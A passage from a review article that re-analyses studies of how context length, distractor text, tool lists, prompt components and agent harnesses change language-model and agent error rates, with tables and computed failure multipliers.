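The evidence is limited, though. Ghaffari and colleagues report a drop of 11.1 points for Claude, with an interval from 2.8 to 22.2, and call it the only statistically significant difference in the study. These figures are consistent with four errors in 36 questions. If so, an exact version of McNemar's test, which Jadhav and colleagues used for their coding prompts, gives p = 0.125 (computed). The multiplier is undefined because there were no errors at baseline, and with 36 questions the true baseline error rate could be as high as 8%.

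In a separate test, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact and several decoys among sentences from a novel and asked GPT-4o to find the fact. It was right in all 10 trials with 100 sentences, and in 8 of 10 with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys. With two errors in ten trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so these results are weak evidence that accuracy levels off after 300 sentences. The researchers call for an experiment that crosses context length with the kind of distractor.

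### GraphNIAH and its null results

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested newer models on a harder task. The context lists scientific papers and their references, and the model has to find the papers connected to a given one through a chain of citations. Neither context length nor distractor type had a clear effect.

| | Accuracy across lengths | Accuracy across distractor types |
|---|---|---|
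| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38–44% | 41–50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60–71% | 72–88% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | not tested | 38–46% |

Gemini's null result for context length seems to reflect the small sample more than a true absence of effect. Its accuracy fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000. The failure rate rose by a factor of 1.4, but with at most 100 examples per length, the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a doubling (computed). Tran and Saparov would have needed about 290 examples per length to reliably detect a drop in accuracy of this size.

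GPT-5.6 Luna never answers a counting question correctly, and about a third of the examples are counting questions. It gets these wrong with or without added text, so they pull any multiplier toward 1. On yes-or-no questions with long chains, it answers "no" almost every time instead of searching for the answer, so more text can do little further damage.

The distractor types were computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages and extra citation networks. Gemini failed 12% of the time with essays and 28% with code, or 2.3 times as often (computed). A test across all five types gave p = 0.03, but no pair of types differed significantly after Tran and Saparov corrected for ten comparisons. The samples are too small to rule out a large effect.

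The design may also have hidden the effect of the extra citation networks. Every GraphNIAH example already contains at least one network besides the one the model has to search, so there is no condition without same-format distractors. If the first few distractors cause most of the harm, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, replacing the rest of the filler with more networks would change little. The null result would then be correct, but only for contexts that already contain such distractors.

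Tran and Saparov varied one condition at a time and drew the others at random, so their figures are main effects and can't show whether length and distractor type interact.

### Task difficulty and training

In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied distractor density at a fixed length before the ICML paper did, though on only one model. They hid facts about one invented person among biographies of others, and accuracy fell as distractor density rose. Accuracy also dropped less in the middle of the context when the tasks were easier.

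The harm from similar text also grew with task difficulty. Yang and colleagues compared contexts made up of other biographies with contexts made up of unrelated essays. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B, the gap in accuracy was 7.9% for retrieving a single fact and reached 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks. A distractor multiplier measured on a simple search task would therefore be far too low for a task that combines several facts.

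Training also changes the effect. According to Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an open model, a first round of training on synthetic long-context data made the model rely too heavily on the documents it was given. Adding related documents without the answer then cut its scores on factual questions by 30–40%, compared with asking the questions alone. After Yandex trained the model on examples with irrelevant documents, the cut was 10%. For a model with 70% accuracy on the questions alone, the multiplier would fall from 1.7–1.9 to about 1.2 (computed). The documents also lengthened the prompt, so these multipliers combine the effects of distractors and length.

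## Tools and other agent components

An agent is a language model running in a loop with software that lets it act. The software puts the name, description and arguments of each available tool, such as a calendar search or a database query, into the context. The model replies with a call, which names a tool and fills in the arguments, and the software runs the call and adds the response to the context. A longer tool list therefore lengthens the context, as more documents would, and adds distractors, because most tools are irrelevant to any given request.

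Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, built 108 tasks around applications such as Google Sheets and Canvas. The software loads every tool of each application that a task needs, so agents get between 28 and 128 tools per task, and 70 on average. Li and colleagues describe loading every tool this way as normal practice in agent software. They expect unrelated tools to make tasks harder, but offer this as an intuition.

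### From 49 to 741 tools

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy changes with the length of the tool list and the position of the right tool in it. It used 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models make the right tool call, and filled up the tool list with random tools from other requests. The list had 49 tools at about 8,000 tokens and 741 at 120,000, or roughly 165 tokens per tool (computed). The table gives the best and worst accuracy of four models on the subset of single, simple requests.

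| | Best | Worst | Failures, worst against best (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% | × 4 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% | × 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% | × 11 |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 0% | × 17 |

(The percentage drops that the paper prints don't follow from these accuracies.)

Error rates depend on the right tool's position in the list as well as the list's length, and position matters more as the list grows. With 741 tools, ToolACE-8B fails 29% of the time when the right tool is in the best position and 72% when it is in the worst. ToolACE-8B and Llama 3.1 70B tend to do better when the right tool comes late in the list, while Granite 3.1 8B does worst when it comes in the middle. A developer can't simply move the right tool to a good position, because the right tool changes with each request.

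Mistral Large scored zero because, with the longest list of tools, it often wrote out an answer instead of calling a tool. For example, it correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 25 square units, but this counts as a failure because it made no call. Skipping the call would be harmless if the tool were a calculator, but not if it were a booking system.

The number of tools and the length of the context rise together in this experiment, so their effects can't be separated. In a separate test, Kate and colleagues lengthened the conversation instead of the tool list. A fact appeared early in the conversation, in either a user message or a tool response, and the model later had to use it in a call. The table shows failure rates (computed from the accuracies) at 10,000 and 80,000 tokens, with 100 conversations per cell.

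| | Fact from the user | Multiplier | Fact from a tool response | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% → 1% | 0.25 | 62% → 81% | 1.3 |
| ToolACE-8B | 76% → 90% | 1.2 | 9% → 71% | 7.9 |
| BitAgent-8B | 51% → 72% | 1.4 | 13% → 68% | 5.2 |

Llama 3.1 70B rarely fails with 80,000 tokens of conversation when the fact comes from the user (the drop in its failure rate from 4% to 1% could be chance). Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain its failures with long tool lists, although the tasks differ. At 10,000 tokens, the two small models show the opposite pattern and do far better with facts from tool responses. Added length also multiplies their failures most for these facts, partly because they start from so few.

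### JSON calls, code and files

A model usually makes a tool call by writing a JSON object, but it can also write a short program that calls the tools as functions. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods with a third in which the model has to find the tools through files. They gave 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models either a filtered list of only the functions that the request needed or a list of 128 functions. Each model received 31 BFCL requests in each condition.

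| | Accuracy, filtered list | Accuracy, 128 tools | Mean change, in points | Range across models | Failure multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 83.6% | 81.3% | −2.3 | −9.7 to +6.5 | 1.14 |
| Code | 72.6% | 78.1% | +5.5 | −6.5 to +35.4 | 0.80 |
| Files | 54.4% | 22.4% | −32.0 | −54.8 to −9.7 | 1.70 |

(Everything except the mean changes is computed from the accuracies of the individual models.)

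The interaction between list length and the file method is clear, since all 14 models got worse, but few had a multiplier close to 1.70. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 3 failures to 18, a multiplier of 6. GPT-5 nano was already failing most of the time, so it only went from 23 failures to 26, a multiplier of 1.13.

The difference between JSON and code is less certain. Each request counts for 3.2 points, so the mean change for JSON amounts to ten fewer correct answers out of 434. The gain for code comes entirely from five OpenAI models that did badly with the filtered list. The other nine models lost 2.2 points on average (computed), about the same as with JSON.

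Patel and colleagues suggest that the richer context helped the weaker models identify the right function, but this is hard to accept because the filtered list contains no wrong functions to choose. Three of the five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini) are known to write a backslash and an "n" where a script needs a line break, which crashes the script. They may have done this less often with the long list. A count of crashes under each list would show whether they did.

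The small effect with JSON was also measured on an easy test, in which the extra tools came from unrelated domains. An agent that loads every tool of a calendar application will have several that resemble the right one. If similar tools do as much harm as similar passages in a document, a multiplier of 1.14 for 128 tools is too low for such an agent.

The effect of switching from JSON to code depends on the model and the task. With code, GPT-4.1 has 2.1 times as many failures on a general set of 309 requests, and its failures rise from 1 to 31 on 52 requests where one call depends on another. Claude Sonnet 5 has 0.9 times as many failures on the general set, and its failures drop from 10 to 2 on the 52 dependent requests (all figures computed).

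Some conditions have no effect until they pass a threshold. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its tool calls in JSON, it made every required call on requests that needed up to 70 at once, but did so on 75% of requests that needed 72 and on none that needed 100. When it used code, it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls even with JSON. As with text formats in short contexts, tests below the threshold would show no difference between JSON and code.

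### Thirty-two combinations of five components

Besides tools, developers often add instructions on how the agent should work. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a short block of text in the system prompt, so "memory" is an instruction to keep track of facts, not a storage system. The tool-use block describes commands to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer.

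The main model is Llama 3.1 8B, and the two tests are HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Liu ran all 32 combinations once on 100 questions from each test, then repeated 16 of the HotpotQA combinations with ten random seeds. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

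| | HotpotQA, F1 (ten seeds) | GSM8K, accuracy (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use alone | 0.233 | 22% |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.193 | 33% |
| Tool use, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 | 43% |
| All five components | 0.177 | 24% |

On HotpotQA, an agent with only tool use has a 32% higher F1 score than one with all five components (p = 0.023). But if 1 − F1 is used as the failure rate, the rate with all five components is only 1.07 times the rate with tool use alone (computed), because both F1 scores are low.

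The best combination on GSM8K has three components. Reflection lowers the score of a tool-using agent on HotpotQA but seems to raise it on GSM8K, which would be a crossover interaction between component and task. However, the GSM8K figures come from a single run, and the tool-use component differs between the two tests.

Liu also warns developers against adding components one at a time, claiming that on GSM8K they would stop at tool use alone. That claim contradicts the published accuracies, which rise from 22% with tool use alone to 33% when reflection is added, and then to 43%, the best score in the table, when structured reasoning is added too.

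### The main-effects model

One of Liu's results favors separability. The model

score = c + w₁ × planning + w₂ × tools + w₃ × memory + w₄ × reasoning + w₅ × reflection

gives each component a fixed effect, where each component counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Fitted to the 32 HotpotQA scores, this model explains 91.6% of their variance (R² = 0.916). A larger model with an extra term for each of the ten pairs of components explains 93.7%.

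Adding parameters never worsens a model's fit, so Liu also tested prediction by leaving out one cell, fitting the model to the other 31, and predicting the missing score, repeating this for every cell. The main-effects model gets an R² of 0.872 on the left-out cells, and the pairwise model gets only 0.748. Liu concludes that the interference between components is mostly additive and that developers can assess each component independently. The main-effects model adds the components' effects in F1 points, but multiplying them would predict almost the same scores because the multipliers are all fairly close to 1.

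The left-out scores contain less information than they seem to. In a full factorial experiment with one score per cell, every cell has the same influence on the fit. Leaving a cell out therefore raises its prediction error by a fixed factor, which depends only on the number of parameters k:

left-out R² = 1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − k/32)²

This gives the published figures to within rounding, with k = 6 and R² = 0.916 or k = 16 and R² = 0.937. The pairwise model has half as many parameters as there are cells, so leaving cells out multiplies its squared errors by four. It would need an R² of about 0.968 to match the main-effects model (computed). Its worse result therefore shows that 32 scores are too few to estimate 16 parameters, not that components don't interact. Adding only one pair term, for reasoning with reflection, gives a left-out R² of 0.875 (also computed), slightly better than main effects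 alone. However, this term is the largest of the ten, and choosing it after seeing the results inflates that figure.

Tool use accounts for most of the good fit. Combinations with tool use average 0.204, and those without it average 0.043. A model with tool use as its only predictor explains 86% of the variance and has a left-out R² of 0.842 (computed). Liu acknowledges that part of this effect comes from scoring, because an agent without the tool-use block also lacks the command for submitting an answer.

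An engineer who has already decided to use tools would care about the other 16 cells. In those cells, the main effects of the remaining four components explain 37% of the variance and predict left-out cells worse than the plain average does (computed). The variation among the 16 scores may be mostly noise, since their standard deviation is 0.040 and a single combination varies by about 0.038 between seeds. One run of 100 questions per cell is too little to measure the separate effects of these components or their interactions.

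The ten-seed averages allow a better check. If reflection had a fixed effect, it would change the score by the same amount wherever it was added (differences computed):

| Reflection added to | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Tool use | −0.040 |
| Tool use, memory | −0.034 |
| Tool use, reasoning | +0.005 |
| Tool use, planning, reasoning | −0.011 |
| Tool use, planning, memory, reasoning | −0.004 |

Reflection seems to do harm only when the prompt lacks the structured-reasoning block. Each change has a standard error of about 0.017, and the two groups' averages differ by about two standard errors. This difference is suggestive, but the groups were chosen after the results were known.

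A control for prompt length also leaves open whether extra components hurt performance by adding length. Liu replaced components with meaningless padding of the same length, and the score fell to about 0.03, compared with nearly 0.2 for the real components. Since 0.03 is typical of agents without tools, the padding seems to have replaced the tool-use block too. Testing the effect of length would require an agent with the tool-use block plus padding.

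### Sign flips

Liu also looked for interactions by testing for diminishing returns, which would mean that a component helps a large set of components no more than it helps a smaller set inside it. There are 325 ways to choose a small set, a larger set containing it and a component to add to both. In 183 of them (56.3%), the component helped the larger set more.

If every component had a fixed effect, the two gains would be equal apart from noise, and noise would make the larger set's gain the higher one about half the time. The 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 43% to 66%, which includes 50%, so Liu doesn't claim that the rate differs from chance. The 325 comparisons also reuse the same 32 scores about 40 times each, so they provide far less evidence than 325 independent comparisons would.

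Liu gives more weight to the median ratio between the two gains, which is 0.52 with an interval well below 1. But noise also lowers this ratio. If both gains were pure noise, they would have opposite signs half the time, making the ratio negative, and the ratio would be below 1 in about three quarters of comparisons.

In 18 of the 20 largest violations, a component hurts the smaller set and helps the larger one. For example, adding structured reasoning lowers the score for tool use alone from 0.284 to 0.217, but raises the score for tool use with planning and reflection from 0.160 to 0.254. That would be a crossover interaction, but these scores come from single runs. Over ten seeds, the score of 0.254 falls to 0.170, the lowest of the 11 combinations that Liu lists. The drop from adding structured reasoning to tool use alone also shrinks, from 0.068 to 0.018.

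The largest of 325 noisy differences tend to involve cells that happened to score unusually high or low. Each violation compares four scores, so with tools in all four cells, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.08 (computed). The 20 largest start at 0.096, and none is significant after Liu's correction for the number of comparisons.

### The same components on other models

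The effect of combining components on one model doesn't reliably predict the effect on another. In single runs, adding reflection to tool use lowers the HotpotQA score by 0.072 on Llama 3.1 8B and raises it by 0.072 on Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over ten seeds, the drop at 8B is smaller but still clear, at 0.040 (p = 0.008). Liu didn't repeat the 70B run, and a gain of 0.072 on 100 questions could be chance.

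This reversal does not appear in the average effects. Over all 32 combinations, reflection adds 0.006 on the smaller model and 0.017 on the larger one (computed), so a reader who saw only the main effects would add it to both. A main-effects model can also fit the scores well and still miss the reversal. On the 70B model, tool use alone explains 97.5% of the variance, yet across the 16 combinations with tools, the correlation between the two models' scores is only 0.31 (both computed), so the best additions for one model are a poor guide to the best additions for the other.

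On Claude Haiku 4.5, the components make almost no difference. Tool use alone scores 0.396, and all five components together score 0.398. Liu takes this as a sign that more capable models tolerate redundant instructions. That may be true, but Haiku scores no higher than the 70B model, and 0.4 is far below the maximum score. Something common to every combination, such as the four-step limit or F1's penalty for extra words, may be lowering its score.

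Prompt wording and the order of prompt blocks also affect performance. When Liu rewrote the prompts in three equivalent versions, tool use alone beat all five components together in every version, but the rankings of six combinations agreed only weakly across versions (correlations of 0.14 to 0.49). In a smaller test, the best order of the planning and tool-use blocks scored 62% higher than the worst.

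### Simulated users, pruning and summaries

In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) studied components that change what the software does rather than only adding instructions. Their agent splits hotel bills and other receipts into separate lines in a Microsoft accounting program, and succeeds only if the unallocated amount reaches exactly zero.

One component is a second model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions. It raises GPT-5's completion rate on the hotel tasks from 8% to 71%, which multiplies the failure rate by 0.32 (computed). This happens because GPT-5 often stops to ask for confirmation, and without a simulated user it gets no reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely stalls in this way and completes 88% of the tasks without a simulated user, so the component can prevent few such failures.

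The other components manage the agent's history. Pruning keeps only the last five tool calls and their responses, and a summary then describes some of the calls that pruning removed. The failure rates and multipliers are computed from the completion rates:

| | Full history | Pruned | Pruned, with summary | Multiplier for pruning | Multiplier for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hotels | 29.0% | 21.0% | 8.4% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
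| GPT-5, travel | 24.0% | 13.4% | 5.0% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5, meals and gifts | 24.4% | 10.6% | 3.9% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Sonnet 4.5, hotels | 12.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The summary's multiplier is very similar across GPT-5's three kinds of receipt. Some of that agreement is luck, since only six to eight failures remain in each of the travel and meals cells. The three tasks are also similar and belong to one program. The multiplier is higher for Sonnet, but the difference may not come from the model, because Sonnet had few failures to begin with and ran without the simulated user.

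The factor by which the summary changes the error rate probably depends on pruning. Lodha and colleagues sorted GPT-5's failures on the hotel tasks by cause. Pruning cut the errors caused by reading an outdated version of the form from 34 to 6, but raised the number of cases where the agent finished too early from 9 to 18, because the agent could no longer see how much money was left to allocate. Adding the summary cut those cases to 3. With the full history there were only 9 such cases to prevent, so a summary should help much less there. The researchers added the components one after another and never tested a summary without pruning.

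## Agent harnesses and the models they run

A *harness*, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools, memory and instructions. It includes the system prompt, the tools and the control loop. Developers usually pick a finished harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and choose a model to run in it, rather than assembling one from components. A table of error-rate multipliers would need one factor per harness that holds for every model.

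### The interaction residual

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran each of ten models in each of seven harnesses, a full factorial experiment with 70 cells. The 274 work tasks included cleaning sales data and updating a code repository. A program checks the files the agent leaves behind and gives credit for each completed part of the task, but breaking a safety rule sets the score to zero.

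No model or harness is an obvious baseline here, so Yao and colleagues measure interactions from averages:

residual = cell − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Two of the models and two of the harnesses are enough to show how this works (averages computed):

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 69.54 | 66.92 | 68.23 |
| **Kimi K3** | 60.01 | 69.49 | 64.75 |
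| **Harness's average** | 64.78 | 68.21 | 66.49 |

Kimi is 1.74 points below the overall average of 66.49, and Claude Code is 1.71 below it. If these two effects were additive, Kimi in Claude Code would score 66.49 − 1.74 − 1.71 = 63.04. It scores 60.01, so the residual is about −3. The other three cells have residuals of the same size, because the residuals in every row and column must sum to zero.

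The same interaction produces a larger residual when measured from a baseline than when measured from averages. With Luna in OpenCode as the baseline, adding the separate effects predicts 69.49 + 69.54 − 66.92 = 72.11 for Kimi in Claude Code, which is 12.1 points too high. In a 2×2 table, the residual from averages is always a quarter of the residual from a baseline. The residuals in *Harness-Bench* therefore can't be compared directly with those Jadhav and colleagues calculated for coding prompts.

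### Residuals across the 70 cells

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap | Best harness | Lead over second best (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 | 73.1 | 6.6 | OpenClaw | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 | 69.6 | 5.5 | Goose | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 | 69.5 | 5.0 | Claude Code | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 8.5 | OpenCode | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.8 | 69.9 | 5.1 | Goose | 0.4 |
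| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3 | 69.5 | 5.2 | Codex | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.9 | 68.3 | 7.4 | Codex | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 9.5 | OpenCode | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.2 | 59.6 | 7.4 | Hermes | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 25.9 | 65.1 | 39.2 | OpenCode | 2.7 |

Six of the seven harnesses come first for at least one model, but this is weak evidence of interaction. The difference between two harnesses on the same model has a standard error of about 1.8 points (computed from two published intervals), and only Qwen's lead exceeds that. The low scores are more informative, and they mostly show a main effect, since Nanobot is the worst harness for six of the ten models.

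Qwen has the two largest residuals, −24.4 in Goose and −13.7 in Nanobot (both computed). Among the other nine models, the only residual larger than 5 points in either direction is −6.95, for Kimi in Claude Code.

Qwen's bad result in Goose also distorts the residuals of the other models. It lowers Goose's average from 66.5 to 62.5, so eight of the other nine models appear to suit Goose unusually well (computed). Yao and colleagues point out that the residual for GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose falls from +4.62 to +1.92 when they leave Qwen out. Without Qwen, the root-mean-square residual is about 1.7 points, compared with roughly 1.1 expected from chance (both computed). The other nine models therefore seem to interact with the harnesses, but mostly only slightly.

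Qwen's trouble in Goose starts with the lack of a tool for reading text files, which models have to read through the command line instead. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to read a file. Other models switched to the command line. Qwen sometimes did too, but then kept reconsidering its plan without writing any output.

Because the scores include partial credit, they don't convert directly into failure rates. If anything short of full credit counts as a failure, switching from OpenCode to Codex raises GLM-5.3's failure rate from 64.2% to 77.7%, a multiplier of 1.21, while Gemma's multiplier is 0.93 (all computed). These multipliers are close to 1 partly because failure rates are so high. Even if GLM-5.3 failed every time in Codex, its multiplier would be only 1.56.

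The best harness for a model can also depend on the kind of task. On 71 tasks that require recovering from an error, Gemma's rate of full credit is 8.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in Goose. On the other 203 tasks, it is 7.4 points lower. Kimi's scores in Codex and OpenClaw are about 2 points apart on the general tasks, but on a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, it scores 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw.

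To test whether anyone could exploit these interactions, Yao and colleagues chose harnesses using some tasks and scored them on the rest. Choosing a harness for each model instead of one for all ten raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points, which removed roughly 4% of the failures (computed). The mean score changed by at most 0.14 points in either direction. A single well-chosen harness probably avoids the worst pairings already, and the small differences among the best harnesses are too noisy to guide the choice.

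### Rankings that reverse

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for judging model and harness as a pair. It tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks, plus two *native* pairings, in which a developer's model runs in the developer's own harness, for a total of 66 configurations. One task set, part of Terminal-Bench 4, has 63 hard command-line tasks that an agent either solves or fails. The table shows how many of these each of two models solved.

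| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |

Claude has 1.63 times as many failures in PI as in OpenHands, while GPT has 0.78 times as many (computed), a crossover interaction. The gap between the two models changes by 38 points, which would be about three standard errors even if the four model-harness pairs used different tasks. Averaged over the five models, the harnesses differ by at most 6.7 points, less than the residuals of +15.5 for Claude in OpenHands and +10.0 for GPT in PI (all computed). The average effect of a harness is therefore a poor guide to its effect on either model.

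openJiuwen is the highest-scoring harness for Kimi K3 on all three sets of tasks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points, while the best harness for each of the other four models changes from one set to another.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three simpler harnesses and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. One harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls, another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at each question. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it got 56% correct in ReAct and 84% in the planner, actor and rater harness. This ran counter to Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. A test for interaction between model and harness gave p < 0.0001.

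The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because a programming library couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's servers. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is fair only if the crashes were unrelated to question difficulty, but they occurred when the agent fetched web pages, which harder questions probably require more often.

ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor, so the differences in accuracy may come from the tools rather than the control loop. The other two harnesses had identical tools, and they raised Opus's odds of a correct answer over ReAct by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6 (computed from the robust coefficients). But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.2% of the harder questions correctly with the three-role harness and 86.0% with the plan-first harness, so the control loop may matter for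 some models.

A large effect of harness on a single model doesn't show that harness and model interact. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in a standard harness and 99% in one with features designed by the model's developer. The model fails 40 times as often in the standard harness, but the two scores fill only half of a 2×2 table of models and harnesses. If a second model improved just as much in the second harness, the gap would be a main effect of harness. The developer's features might help its own models most, but showing that would require running other developers' models in both harnesses.

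### Harness swaps and reruns

An agent's results also vary between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared this variation with the effects of swapping the harness or the model. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a command line, on real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a rerun, while swapping the model changed 26%.

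Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 tasks, giving twelve comparisons, each between two harnesses running the same model. In eight of them, the 90% interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points.

The exceptions depend on the model. Qwen3.8 27B passes 78.2% of the larger set in Claude Code and 70.1% in OpenCode, so its error rate is 1.37 times as high in OpenCode. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the multiplier is 0.98 (both computed). But on the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

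When few tasks fail, a small difference in percentage points can be a sizeable relative difference. On 391 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 fails 19 in Claude Code and 27 in mini-SWE-agent. That is a difference of 2 points but 1.4 times as many failures (computed), though it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, a 5-point bound on the difference allows a much larger relative change in failures for a model that fails 5% of the time than for one that fails half the time.

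In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a subset of tasks, selected using agents in some harnesses, could predict full results for agents in another. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks averaged 0.92, but the predictions explained only 65% of the variance in scores. The rank correlation does not show that models keep their ranks when the harness changes, because each ranked agent was a model together with its harness. If a model fell from first place to last in a new harness, the ranking could still be predicted perfectly as long as the subset captured the fall.

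### The same total from different tasks

A harness can change which tasks a model solves more than it changes how many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets full credit on 74 Harness-Bench tasks in Codex and 80 in OpenCode. It solves 49 tasks in both harnesses, 25 only in Codex and 31 only in OpenCode. Each task was run only once in each harness, so some of these 56 differences must be due to chance.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of this variation comes from the harness. They used about 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results on nine benchmarks. They modeled the log-odds of solving a task as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the harness and their pairings. A *variance component* measures how much variation comes from one of these sources. They estimated an 84% probability that the variance component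 for pairings of task and harness is larger than the one for pairings of task and model.

Task difficulty therefore seems to depend on the harness at least as much as on the model. In Liu and Han's results, however, swapping the model changed twice as many outcomes as swapping the harness. The kinds of harness compared may explain the difference. The leaderboard mostly compares a general-purpose harness with one built for a particular benchmark, whereas Liu and Han compared three established coding agents. The same model edited much the same files in all three.

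This matters for rankings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of ranking complete systems (a model with its harness) between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models themselves, it is between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks help only up to a limit:

maximum reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × harness) / number of harnesses)

Here V(model) is the variance between models and V(model × harness) is the variance from their pairings with harnesses. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because it wouldn't reduce the variance from the pairings. The estimates are rough, since each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the agreement between rankings in two harnesses is 0.15, with an interval from nearly 0 to 0.58. Most models also ran each task only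 once in each harness, so random variation between runs can't be separated from interactions among task, model and harness.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found large interactions often compared harnesses without equalizing their limits, which differed widely. PI has no default time limit on commands, and Li and colleagues found 34 runs on two sets of tasks stuck on a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra usually avoids this by setting its own limits. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi. On two of the three sets of tasks, openJiuwen also showed the model how much time was left. In each case, a model's usual behavior interacts with a particular harness setting.

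Liu and Han used the same step limit and the same threshold for shortening the conversation, yet one of their exceptions also seems to involve a setting. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This ended 34 of Qwen's runs, 33 of which failed. On 73 affected tasks, each run twice, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher length limit (p = 0.076). As with unreadable answers on multiple-choice tests, the multiplier is therefore specific to one version and configuration of the software.

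Single runs make differences look more certain than they are. Yao and colleagues and Li and colleagues counted one run per task. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, with a corrected p-value of 0.024. Over both runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the 38-point shift between Claude and GPT, but it could easily explain many of the changes in which harness came first.

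Whether a model runs in its own developer's harness explains less of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, Terminal-Bench, it scored 7.9 points below OpenHands. Codex was not the best harness for GPT on any of the three. Liu and Han found that running Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave it at most a small advantage.

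Averaging over models hides much of the difference between harnesses. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, the harnesses' averages are within 1.5 points of each other, but differences for single models range from −14 to +9 points. An engineer choosing one harness for many models can reasonably use the average, but it is of little use in choosing a harness for a single model.

The size of a harness effect also depends on how many decisions the harness makes for the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a data-collection test whose harness handled retries, duplicates and submission. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to make these decisions themselves and the scorer compared their answers with the correct data, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Scoring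 against the correct data alone didn't separate the models, because the original harness made them submit identical data. Adding such a harness would barely help the strongest model but would remove nearly all of the weakest model's failures.

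## Harness and question format in safety tests

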